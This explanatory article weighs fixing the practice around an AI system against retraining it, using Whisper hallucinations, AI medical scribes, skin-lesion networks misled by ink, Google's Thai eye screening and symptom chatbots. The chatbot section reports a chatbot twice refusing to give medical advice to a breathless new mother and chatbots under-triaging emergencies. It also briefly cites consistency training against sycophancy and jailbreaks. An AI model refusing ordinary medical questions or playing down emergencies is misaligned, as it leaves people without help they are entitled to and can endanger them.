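# When to fix the practice around an AI system and when to fix the model

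## Where a safety fix can be made and what it costs

AI systems that perform well in testing can still fail once people start using them. In a model fix, a developer retrains the system, fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples) or replaces it. A practice fix changes something outside the model, such as how people prepare the input data or who checks the output. The two differ in how much trouble they prevent, what they cost and who does the extra work. An organisation can use both.

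One everyday example is Whisper, an AI model OpenAI released in 2022 that turns recorded speech into text in 99 languages. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports about 4.6 million downloads a month for one version, large-v3. When a recording contains silence or background noise, Whisper often outputs a fluent sentence that nobody spoke, an error researchers call hallucination.

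In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 audio clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection that includes speakers with aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio, and 38% of these invented passages were explicitly harmful, for example because they described violence. In one example from Koenecke (2024), a speaker describes a boy who is about to take an umbrella, and the transcript adds that he killed a number of people.

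Whisper invents text because part of it is a text predictor guided by the sound. When the sound carries little information, Zolkepli explains, the predictor produces whatever text is likely, and it has had little training in producing nothing. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* that two phrases, "thank you" and "thanks for watching", made up about 35% of the invented text. They trace such phrases to the video transcripts in Whisper's training data.

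### Four places to fix the same failure

Zolkepli changed the model by training Whisper on data that included noise, music and silence, all with an empty transcript as the correct answer, and 22,845 synthetic clips in which a voice does speak the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. In the best resulting version, the share of silent clips that produced words fell from 61.9% to 2.4%, although the set held only 42 clips, so the count fell from 26 to one. On 4,421 real recordings without speech, the share fell from 99.9% to 47.8%, which is probably closer to what a user would see. The new version also recovered 82.7% of the phrases that somebody did speak, up from 69.8%. However, across 58 other languages, the average character error rate (wrong, missing or extra characters per correct character) rose from 0.305 to 0.398. English word errors rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, so an English test would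 have shown little of the damage.

The spoken phrases in the training mix mattered a great deal. Mesolitica, a Malaysian developer, had fine-tuned large-v3-turbo, a smaller version of Whisper, with non-speech audio but without those counterexamples. This made the model less likely to transcribe any audio, including real speech. Zolkepli found that it produced words on just 16.7% of the silent clips, but it also recovered only 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 68.0% before Mesolitica's fine-tuning, and returned nothing for 58% of clips of repeated speech.

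A second option is to clean the input. Barański and colleagues added noise before and after the speech in recordings, then used a voice activity detector, a program that finds the stretches where someone is talking, and passed only those stretches to Whisper. With a detector called SileroVAD, the share of files with detected hallucinations fell from 21.3% to 0.2%, and the word error rate fell from 104.8% to 8.0%. (The rate can exceed 100% because every invented word counts as an error.) With another detector, WebRTC, hallucinations were still detected in 12.5% of files, and the word error rate was still 68.3%. The effectiveness of an input convention (a rule for preparing data before it reaches the model) therefore depends on the tool used to apply it.

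The same researchers built a software guard, a program outside the model that limits or checks what it does whatever the user does. Theirs deletes repeated fragments and known invented phrases from the finished transcript. It reduced detected hallucinations to 0.0%, but that result was guaranteed because the researchers used the same list to detect the phrases and to remove them. The word error rate is a fairer measure. It was 17.1% with the filter alone and 6.5% with the filter and SileroVAD together. A phrase filter also has to keep things that people really say, so Barański and colleagues left common English expressions off the list. As a result, the filter lets through "thank you", the most frequent invented phrase.

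Whisper's own code contains another safeguard, a threshold that discards a segment when the model rates it as probably silent. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a program for running models at scale, has no such setting, so an operator who moves to vLLM can lose the safeguard without changing the model.

That leaves people and the way they organise their work. Many clinics now use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports findings of these errors from Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog. In *One note in three* (2026), a census of 565 notes from three scribes already on the market, a panel verified 618 findings of error, which came to roughly 265 distinct errors after grouping.

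The usual remedy is a rule that the clinician must read and correct the draft before signing, which works only if the clinician remembers and follows it. *For the record*, a review of such tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also cites a simulation in which editing took an average of 4.5 minutes a note.

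Reviewers do not always catch errors in AI-written drafts. *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. Adherence, meaning how often people do what a practice fix requires, is hard to observe outside such experiments. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 41% of users reported correcting nearly all their AI-written notes and 16% reported correcting a tenth or fewer. But corrections are a poor measure of checking, because a doctor may read a note carefully and find nothing to correct.

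### What it means for a model to ignore something

Many AI failures have a common form: a change that should make no difference to the output does make one. The property that is missing is invariance, which has a short definition:

f(x) = f(t(x)) for every irrelevant change t

Here f is the model, x is an input, and t is a change to that input, such as adding two seconds of room noise on either side of a spoken phrase. An invariant model gives the same transcript with or without the noise. Zolkepli ran almost exactly this test. Whisper large-v3 recovered 69.8% of bare phrases and 68.5% of the same phrases with room noise around them. The Mesolitica version, which was better at staying silent, recovered 41.1% and 35.4%, so the irrelevant noise affected it more.

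Retraining for invariance means giving the model both an input x and its altered version t(x), and adjusting the model whenever the two outputs differ. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to chatbots, so that a leading question or a manipulative preamble does not alter the answer. The definition of invariance covers every irrelevant change, but developers can train only on the changes they think of. They also have to decide which changes are irrelevant, because the equation doesn't specify this and would be satisfied even by a transcriber that output the same sentence for every recording.

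The danger on that side is over-invariance, which means ignoring a change in the input that should have altered the output. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) measured it in two small language models in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They compared four training methods meant to stop the models from following hints, such as "I believe the answer is B", to wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. All four worked on the kind of hint used in training, but hints that named the correct answer lost about as much influence as hints that named a wrong one. The benefit also depended on the hint's position, which in training was before the question. When the hint came at the very end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the unwanted effect.

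### Alarms and the people who answer them

Many practice fixes rely on a program that scores each case and raises an alarm when the score passes a set level, the threshold. Suppose that such a program checks 1,000 AI-written notes, of which 20 contain a serious error. These counts are fictitious:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Serious error | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No serious error | 98 | 882 | 980 |
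| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of notes with serious errors that the program flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of notes without serious errors that it leaves alone, here 882 of 980, or 90%. Even at these rates, only 16 of the 114 alarms, about 14%, point to a serious error, because such errors are rare and a small false-alarm rate across many sound notes produces many false alarms.

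A lower threshold would catch more errors and raise more false alarms. AUC ("area under the curve") describes a scoring program without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the program scores a random true case above a random harmless one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A good AUC does not guarantee a usable alarm. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested automatic checkers on clinical notes, using a close variant of AUC that compares each faulty note with a clean version of the same note. One checker scored 0.809 at spotting missing facts, but under its own alarm rule it flagged 98.7% of the clean notes. Another scored 0.670 but caught 36.9% of the notes with missing facts while flagging 6.2% of the clean ones.

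Those rates came from notes in which researchers had planted the omissions. On 261 notes from real scribes, the second checker's rule caught 85.1% of the notes with omissions but also flagged 44.2% of the others. After the researchers reset the threshold, it caught 32.2% and wrongly flagged 5.2%. The checker costs less than five cents a note to run, excluding the cost of the human-labelled clean notes that each new user needs to set the threshold.

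Thresholds involve the same trade-off when no person answers the alarm. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) adjust the signals inside Whisper so that it more readily rejects a clip as silent. The method is hard to place among the four because it works inside the model but leaves the trained weights unchanged. When applied to every clip, it cut invented text in a set of environmental sounds from 44.25% of clips to 1.50%, but it also discarded 9.69% of real speech in a set of audiobook recordings. Applying it only to clips that Whisper already rated as possibly silent left invented text in 8.38% of the environmental clips and reduced the loss of real speech to 1.85%. They suggest sending doubtful clips to a human reviewer, which would save the speech but add to reviewers' workload.

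That workload matters because of alert fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many warnings or requests for approval. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 clinicians in and around New York City, who typically received more than 4,000 care reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. They accepted less than 1% of drug alerts. The study was observational, so other differences between clinicians may explain part of the pattern. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how, after enough false alarms, clinicians dismiss alerts out of habit and miss the true ones too.

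### Comparing the costs

A simple calculation puts these pieces together. It needs eight quantities:

- N, the number of times people use the system
- p, the share of uses in which the trouble arises
- h, the harm each time, in money
- c, the extra effort that the practice fix adds to each use
- a, the share of the trouble that the practice fix prevents
- F, the one-off cost of retraining the model and testing it again
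- r, the share of the trouble that is left after retraining
- s, the loss per use from side effects of retraining, such as Whisper's weaker results in other languages

The practice fix costs effort on every use, plus the harm that it fails to prevent:

Nc + Np(1 − a)h

The model fix costs the retraining, plus the remaining harm and the side effects:

F + Nprh + Ns

Setting the two equal and solving for N gives the break-even point:

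N = F / (c + ph(1 − a − r) − s)

The denominator is how much the model fix saves per use compared with the practice fix. If it is positive, retraining pays for itself once use passes N; otherwise it never does.

In a made-up example, retraining costs $200,000, the practice fix adds $0.20 of effort to each use, and trouble arises in 2% of uses, doing $50 of harm each time. Retraining leaves 30% of the trouble (r = 0.3) and has side effects worth $0.05 a use. If the practice fix prevents 80% of the trouble (a = 0.8), it costs $0.40 a use in effort and remaining harm, against $0.35 for the retrained model. Retraining then saves $0.05 a use, so it pays for itself only above 4 million uses. If the practice fix prevents only 20% of the trouble (a = 0.2), it costs $1.00 a use. Retraining then saves $0.65 a use and pays for itself above about 308,000 uses. Doing nothing would also cost $1.00 a use,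 because the effort this weaker practice fix takes equals the harm it prevents.

The result is sensitive to quantities that organisations seldom know well. With a = 0.85 instead of 0.8, or with side effects of $0.10 instead of $0.05, the saving disappears and the model fix never pays for itself. The value of a is also a product of several factors. If an alarm catches 80% of errors and its readers act on half of the true alarms, it prevents at most 40% of the trouble. *From authoring to editing*, a proposal for training doctors to use AI scribes, notes that published studies of these tools measure time and workload but not whether clinicians catch the errors. It is also easy to set c too low. At a fictitious $120 an hour, the 4.5 minutes of editing in the scribe simulation would cost $9 a note, 45 times the figure in the example.

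### What the calculation leaves out

The formula adds up costs as if one party paid them all. In practice the provider, the organisation that makes an AI system, usually pays for retraining, while the deployer, the organisation that uses it, supplies the staff who do the checking. A practice fix therefore looks almost free to a provider that counts only its own spending. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, described the same problem in computer security. Users have good reason to ignore advice on passwords and warnings, because the effort of following it far outweighs the fairly small losses it prevents. In medicine, the people who do the checking also take on blame for errors. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on AI scribes, found that the guidance treats the clinician's check as the central safeguard, and one Australian document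 leaves the clinician responsible for the accuracy of the summary. Some laws and standards limit both parties' choice by ranking design changes above instructions.

Some harms can't sensibly be given a dollar value, and an average doesn't show how harms are distributed. An h of $50 could mean a small nuisance every time or a $50,000 injury once in a thousand times. Koenecke and colleagues found more hallucinations for speakers with longer pauses, a symptom of aphasia. A fix that looks adequate on average may still leave those speakers with most of the invented text.

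Finally, a and r change over time. Ancker and colleagues found no steady decline in responses to newly introduced reminders, but they cite another study in which doctors' response to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Retrained models also get worse as the data they receive in use diverge from their training data. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) therefore treats retraining as a repeated decision that depends on forecasts of future performance, which means incurring F more than once. Even small changes in a or r can matter. In the example with a = 0.8, the break-even point falls from 4 million uses to about 1.3 million if a drops to 0.7, and there is no break-even point if r rises from 0.3 to 0.35.

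## Medical photographs: ink on skin and blurred eye images

Medical programs that read photographs depend heavily on how people take the pictures. Researchers have advised dermatologists to keep ink out of the frame when using one such program for skin cancer. This takes almost no effort. In Thailand, a program for eye disease accepted only photographs above a set quality, and nurses often could not take good enough ones in the rooms and time they had.

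### Ink and rulers in skin photographs

Dermatologists examine moles through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that can also take photographs. Some mark lesions on the skin with a violet surgical marker. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested how this ink affects a convolutional neural network, a common kind of image-recognition model. The network was on the European market as a medical device. They photographed 130 lesions without ink and then with it. They also cropped the photographs by hand to remove the markings.

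| Photographs | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Benign moles wrongly flagged (of 107) | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No ink | 22 | 17 | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 | 58 | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 97.2% | 0.993 |

Ink more than tripled the false alarms, each of which could lead to unnecessary surgery. The AUC fell much less than the specificity. Ink raised scores across the board, so the network still ranked most melanomas above most moles, but many more moles crossed the fixed threshold. A higher threshold for inked photographs would prevent some of these false alarms, but someone would first have to separate the inked photographs from the clean ones. Cropping gave better results than never using ink, which suggests that other things around the lesion had also distorted the network's scores.

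The likely cause is a spurious cue, a feature that appeared alongside the right answer in training but does not cause it. Winkler, Fink and colleagues suggest that the network learned to associate ink with melanoma because ink was common in the melanoma photographs used for training. Doctors have more reason to mark a lesion that worries them, which would explain why the ink was there. Heat maps, which show the parts of a picture that most affect the score, also linked the false alarms to the blue markings.

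Scale bars can do even more harm than ink. Winkler, Sies and colleagues, from the same Heidelberg group, digitally added scale bars from six manufacturers to photographs of 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas. Without a scale bar, the network's specificity was 87.9%, or 13 false alarms. Four of the six scale bars reduced it to between 43.9% and 0%, and at 0% the network flags every benign mole. The company had trained this network on more than 150,000 images and the one in the ink study on more than 120,000, so a larger training set had not removed the weakness.

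Both studies advise doctors to keep these objects out of photographs meant for the network. Doctors can avoid ink by photographing the skin before marking it. The advice works only if clinics follow it, and nobody appears to have published figures on how often they do.

The most relevant recent study, Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues' *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions* (2025), leaves the question open. It tested Moleanalyzer-Pro, the product from the scale-bar study, in two Australian clinics. The product flagged 72 of 114 melanomas and wrongly flagged 120 of 259 other lesions, with an AUC of about 0.6, not far above guessing. The study does not report whether the photographs contained ink or rulers, and the poor result has other possible explanations. Doctors had already judged every lesion suspicious enough to remove, which made the test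 harder, and three-quarters of the melanomas were at the earliest stage. Miller and colleagues suspect that the training images did not suit Australian patients.

### Retraining a network to ignore ink

In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022) accept that keeping ink out of photographs would work, but they call changing every dermatologist's habits "highly unrealistic". They add that dermatologists might do their work less well without ink and rulers. They give no measurements for either claim. They also reject cropping as a routine remedy, because it takes an experienced dermatologist to avoid cutting away something important.

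Instead, they train a network so that its internal description of a photograph contains as little information about ink as possible. One of their methods, Learning Not to Learn, works like this:

1. The main body of the network, called the feature extractor, turns a photograph into a list of numbers, or features.
2. One output head (a small final layer) uses the features to predict whether the lesion is a melanoma. A second head uses the same features to predict whether the photograph contains ink.
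3. For each head, the training program calculates a gradient, which shows how a small change to each adjustable number in the network would affect that head's error. The program uses the gradients to make both heads more accurate.
4. Before the ink head's gradient reaches the feature extractor, the program multiplies it by a negative number. The extractor therefore changes in the direction that makes ink harder to detect.

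If L stands for the size of an error, the ink head changes to reduce L(ink), while the feature extractor changes to reduce

L(melanoma) − μL(ink)

Here μ sets how much weight the removal of ink receives, and the minus sign represents the reversed gradient. Suppose one feature rises whenever a photograph contains violet. The ink head learns to rely on that feature, and the reversed gradient then weakens the feature's response to violet. The same happens to any other remaining trace of ink. By the end of training, the ink head performs poorly because the features contain little information about ink, and the melanoma head has to rely on the rest of the picture.

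An ink head that was wrong every time would still reveal the ink, because anyone could reverse its answers. Learning Not to Learn therefore includes an extra term, left out of the formula above, that also reduces the information about ink. Turning a Blind Eye instead trains the extractor to produce features that lead the ink head to give equal probabilities for ink and no ink. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei also tested a hybrid that combines this approach with the reversed gradient.

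The test used the Heidelberg photographs. On inked photographs, Learning Not to Learn raised the AUC from 0.902 to 0.957, closing a little over 60% of the gap to the AUC of about 0.99 on clean photographs of the same lesions. On photographs with rulers, the hybrid did best, raising the AUC from 0.831 to 0.958, about three-quarters of the way to the clean result. Learning Not to Learn reached only 0.874 on rulers, so success with one cue did not reliably predict success with the other. Results on clean photographs barely changed, so the test gave no sign of over-invariance.

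The labelling takes work because someone has to record which of the 35,574 training photographs contain ink and which contain a ruler. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei found the ink with a program that searches for its colour, then checked the results by hand. They labelled the rulers entirely by hand. They note that people without medical training can usually do this quickly.

A larger doubt is that they repaired a substitute network, because the commercial product and its training images are proprietary. They deliberately biased the substitute by removing benign inked lesions from the training set and adding many altered copies of inked melanomas, with the number of duplications set at 20, until the bias resembled the one that the Heidelberg group had found. They prepared a separate training set for rulers in the same way. The experiment shows that the method can remove much of a strong, known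 bias, but only the manufacturer could find out how much it would improve the commercial network. A clinic that buys the product can change how it takes photographs, but it cannot retrain the network.

### Other cues and repeat photographs

Each extra head removes only the cue that someone has named and labelled. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei tried the same approach on differences between cameras, using image size as a rough proxy for the camera. With one network design, Turning a Blind Eye raised the AUC on a set of ordinary clinical photographs from 0.775 to 0.889, while Learning Not to Learn lowered it to 0.630. Adding heads for ink or rulers did not beat a single camera head overall. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei also describe an earlier group that tried to remove seven artefacts with seven heads and concluded that Learning Not to Learn was not ready for the task. That group had not tested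 the heads one at a time, so a few bad ones may have spoiled the result.

Scores can also change when there is no obvious cue to remove. For the 2026 poster *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues at Heidelberg took 2,744 photographs of 385 lesions under standard conditions. They varied the zoom, turned the camera in steps of 90 degrees, or took the same picture again. None of this changes the lesion, but the predicted class changed in 7.5% of the repeat photographs. They still describe the network as highly robust, because most scores moved only a little. That is fair on average, but a patient whose score is near the threshold could get a different answer from a second photograph. They recommend that doctors use the network as support and interpret its output alongside their own examination.

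Researchers in Basel advise averaging the scores from three photographs of each lesion. This is an easy change to practice that needs no access to the model. If the variation between photographs is random and independent, averaging three scores reduces their spread by a factor of √3, to about 58% of the original. Averaging would not help with ink, because ink would raise all three scores.

### Eye photographs that the software rejected

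Diabetic retinopathy damages the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and can cause blindness if doctors do not catch it early. Thailand's health ministry aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), an article in MIT Technology Review. The country had around 4.5 million diabetes patients and 200 retinal specialists.

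Before the clinics had the AI system, nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. Results typically came back in one to two weeks, although the article gives ten weeks as the longest wait. Google's system could in principle give an answer in under ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched and interviewed the nurses who used it at 11 Thai clinics.

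Google had trained the model on high-quality scans, so the system rejected any image below a set quality to protect the model's accuracy. This was an input convention enforced by software. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Beede and colleagues describe a conflict between this threshold and the conditions in clinics with few resources.

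Patients whose pictures the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or couldn't miss work. Nurses spent time retaking or editing pictures, and were frustrated when the system rejected one in which they saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections added to the delays because clinics had to upload each image to a remote server. One nurse said her clinic had seen only ten patients in the first two hours, although people had been waiting since 6 a.m.

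Some nurses did benefit. Many nurses could tell that an eye looked abnormal but not how serious the problem was. Beede and colleagues found that they hoped to learn from the system and to use its results to back up their own readings with doctors. Beede told MIT Technology Review that one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, was "unstoppable" with the tool.

The speed of an AI-supported result is valuable in itself. In a Rwandan trial described in *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, 51.5% of patients attended their referral when they received the result immediately, compared with 39.6% when they waited for a human reader. Patients whose photographs the system rejects do not get an immediate result.

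### What changed after the Thai study

Google's team first changed what happened to rejected photographs. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede explains that eye specialists began to review these pictures alongside the patient's medical records, rather than having the system automatically refer every such patient. The aim was to avoid unnecessary travel, missed work and worry. Beede gives no figures for how many journeys this saved. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* describes a similar programme at a Spanish hospital, where an ophthalmologist reviews unreadable images remotely and decides whether the patient needs to come in.

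Remote review takes up the time of specialists, who were already scarce. At Thailand's national target, the programme would screen 2.7 million people a year. If one patient in five had a rejected photograph, each of the 200 specialists would have about 2,700 cases a year to review. That is a fifth of the work of reading everyone's photographs, and remote review spares many patients a trip.

Evidence from other screening programmes suggests that most of those trips would find nothing urgent, but that ignoring unreadable photographs would be dangerous. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people whose first photographs were unreadable. At the next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had some, and 28.4% again had unreadable photographs. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* reports on 799 American Indian and Alaska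 Native patients who had a full eye examination within a year of an unreadable photograph. Of these, 2.6% had the most advanced form of retinopathy and 2.9% had macular oedema, a swelling in the central retina that threatens sight. The researchers concluded that sight-threatening disease was not substantially more common in this group than in other patients.

The Google system performed well on the photographs it graded. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested it on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. Its sensitivity for sight-threatening retinopathy was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked every image as a precaution. Specificity was about 95% for both. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients for disease, poor eyesight or unreadable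 photographs, so that figure does not show how much travel the quality rule caused.

In 2024 Google announced partnerships to deliver 6 million free screenings in India and Thailand over ten years. Recent figures on rejected images in Thai clinics do not appear to be public, so the best guide to later performance comes from India, where the system has screened more than 600,000 people. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) examined one image from each of 4,537 patients photographed between 2019 and mid-2023. The system's sensitivity for severe or more advanced retinopathy was 97.0%, and the few cases it graded too low still qualified for referral.

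However, the system rejected 20.9% of the images, about the same share as in Thailand, while doctors found 13.1% of the same set unreadable. It rejected 947 images and found moderate or worse retinopathy in 674. Either result was enough to refer a patient to a specialist, as was macular oedema. If doctors had reviewed the rejected images first, as in the revised Thai procedure, they could have read at least 351 of them, or 37%. The rest would still have required another photograph or a visit. Rejection was more common for patients over 60 (32.5%) than for younger patients (14.9%).

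Better photographs can help. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, a study of 700 patients photographed with a hand-held camera, drops that widen the pupil reduced the share of patients with at least one unreadable eye from 31.0% to 11.4%. But the Indian clinics already took up to three photographs of each eye and used drops if none was usable, so the 20.9% remained despite these steps. Cataracts and other clouding inside the eye can spoil a photograph even when a nurse takes it carefully.

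The quality threshold is easier to change than the conditions in a clinic. Brant and colleagues explain that Google set it high so that the part of the system that diagnoses disease would receive good pictures, and that each institution could in principle have its own setting. A lower setting would send fewer people to specialists for unreadable images, but the system might miss more disease in the harder pictures it accepted. Accuracy figures can hide this trade-off, because a system can look very accurate when a study leaves out unreadable images, even if it gives many patients no answer. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a 2025 review, cites an earlier review in which nearly 31 studies had left such images out of their results.

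Another AI system in India rejected too few images. According to *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, it accepted 99.5% of the images from 686 eyes. It rejected only four of the 50 eyes that human graders had found unreadable. Its sensitivity for macular oedema was 26.5%. A low rejection rate is therefore no proof of a good system, though these figures do not show that poor images caused the missed cases.

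Google could also retrain the model to read poorer images. MIT Technology Review mentioned this possibility in 2020, but no published test appears to compare a retrained model with the original in the same clinics. The case for retraining therefore rests on the problems the existing rule causes, and it is unknown how much retraining would reduce them.

### Why one rule was cheap and the other expensive

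A dermatologist can keep ink out of a skin photograph in seconds, and the patient does not have to do anything. In the formula, c, the extra effort per use, is therefore close to zero. The weak point is a, the share of the trouble that the rule prevents, because a dermatologist who forgets the rule still gets a score, with nothing to show that ink has raised it.

A nurse in a Thai clinic had much less control over the photograph. Poor light, a long queue, a small pupil or a cataract could each ruin it, even if the nurse knew the rule. The software applied the rule every time, so a forgotten check could not let a bad picture through. Google set the threshold, but the heavy burden of rejected pictures fell mainly on the patients, who had to travel, and on the nurses, who had to explain why.

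Clinics could enforce the ink rule in the same way, with much less inconvenience. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei used a colour search to find inked photographs for their training labels, and a similar check in the camera software could warn a dermatologist while the patient was still in the room. The dermatologist could then wipe off the ink or crop the picture. The check would make mistakes, since the researchers had to correct their labels by hand, but a false warning would only require a second look at the photograph rather than a trip to another clinic.

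## Patients who describe their symptoms to a chatbot

A clinic can tell its staff how to take a photograph, but nobody can train everyone who types symptoms into a chatbot at home. ChatGPT receives more than 40 million health questions a day, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. People mistype, play down their pain and leave out facts they don't realize are important. A chatbot can give bad advice because it reacts to an irrelevant detail, such as a missing capital letter, or because the patient leaves out a relevant one, such as a missed dose of insulin. A fix for one of these problems may not help with the other, and may even make it worse.

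### How typing and tone change the advice

In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues altered patients' messages in nine ways they considered medically irrelevant. They used 61 cancer cases generated by GPT-4 and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors health questions. They left out conditions in which the patient's sex obviously matters, such as ovarian and prostate cancer. They sent the messages to GPT-4, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a model built for medicine.

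For each reply, they recorded whether the model advised the patient to manage the problem at home. A model can answer the same message differently on different runs, so they subtracted the changes that appeared when they sent the original message again. The table gives the remaining change, in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

| Change to the message | Advice on self-care changed | Wrongly moved to self-care |
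|---|---:|---:|
| Colourful, dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Hesitant language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

The last column covers patients who the doctors judged needed more than self-care. On average, the changes wrongly moved about four more cases in every 100 to self-care. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, so a single average score would have hidden the shift.

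The figures for tone are less certain than those for typing. Llama-3-8B, the smaller Llama model, wrote the colourful and hesitant versions and may have altered the medical meaning of some messages, although the researchers checked them by hand. Simple text rules produced the typing changes. Putting a message in lowercase cannot alter its medical meaning, yet it increased wrong advice to stay at home by 4.6 points.

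After the researchers inserted extra spaces into the messages, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients. Across most of the changes, the models were also more likely to wrongly tell women than men that they did not need to see a clinician. Similar gaps appeared when the researchers removed the signs of gender, asked each model to guess the patient's gender, and grouped the patients by that guess. Deleting the word "female" from a message is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

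### What went wrong in conversation

These experiments used finished messages, whereas *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) studied whole conversations, in an experiment with 1,298 people in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and participants acted as though they had the problem at home. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three chatbots (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or any source they liked.

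| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---:|---:|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Participants who used chatbots did no better than the control group on either measure. Science News reports that participants who used a search engine named a relevant condition more than 40% of the time.

Most of the models' ability to name the condition disappeared in the conversation. The models themselves were also weak at choosing an action, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. Even when given every detail, they chose correctly little more than half the time, so better communication alone would not have been enough.

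The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. Participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information in return, according to Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026). People tended to reveal the facts bit by bit, and some ignored a correct diagnosis when the chatbot offered one. That is easier to understand given that replies often mixed good and bad advice and users struggled to tell them apart, as University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports.

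Two participants described the same bleed to GPT-4o, and both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote of having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly advised immediate medical care. The other wrote of a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room, which could have been fatal. The two messages differed in substance, which separates this case from the oversensitivity to wording that Gourabathina and colleagues found, though it looks similar. A severe headache that starts suddenly is a classic sign of this kind of bleed, and the second participant had not said how the headache began, which a doctor would have asked.

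Amelung, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *How sensitive do we want AI to be?*, rated 12 of the longest conversations from the study with a method developed for judging how applicants to medical school talk to patients. The chatbots were polite but rarely asked targeted questions. One user described months of stomach pain and recent vomiting, then asked twice how urgent it was, and both times the chatbot replied that it could find no information. Another user played an exhausted and breathless new mother, and the chatbot refused twice to give medical advice before it brought up heart attacks. Long conversations may go worse than average, so the sample doesn't show how common these problems are.

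### Tests of newer models

Mahdi, a senior author on the trial, told Science News that the chatbots tested were state of the art in late 2024. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with newer models and human participants, but several groups have tested newer models on written cases.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) examined the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases and varied the details to obtain 960 replies. The service recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies, although it recognised classic ones such as stroke. In borderline cases, the advice often became less urgent when the message added that family or friends had played the symptoms down. The patient's sex had no significant effect, but the study was too imprecise to rule out one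 that matters. These were written cases, and the service might do better or worse in a real conversation.

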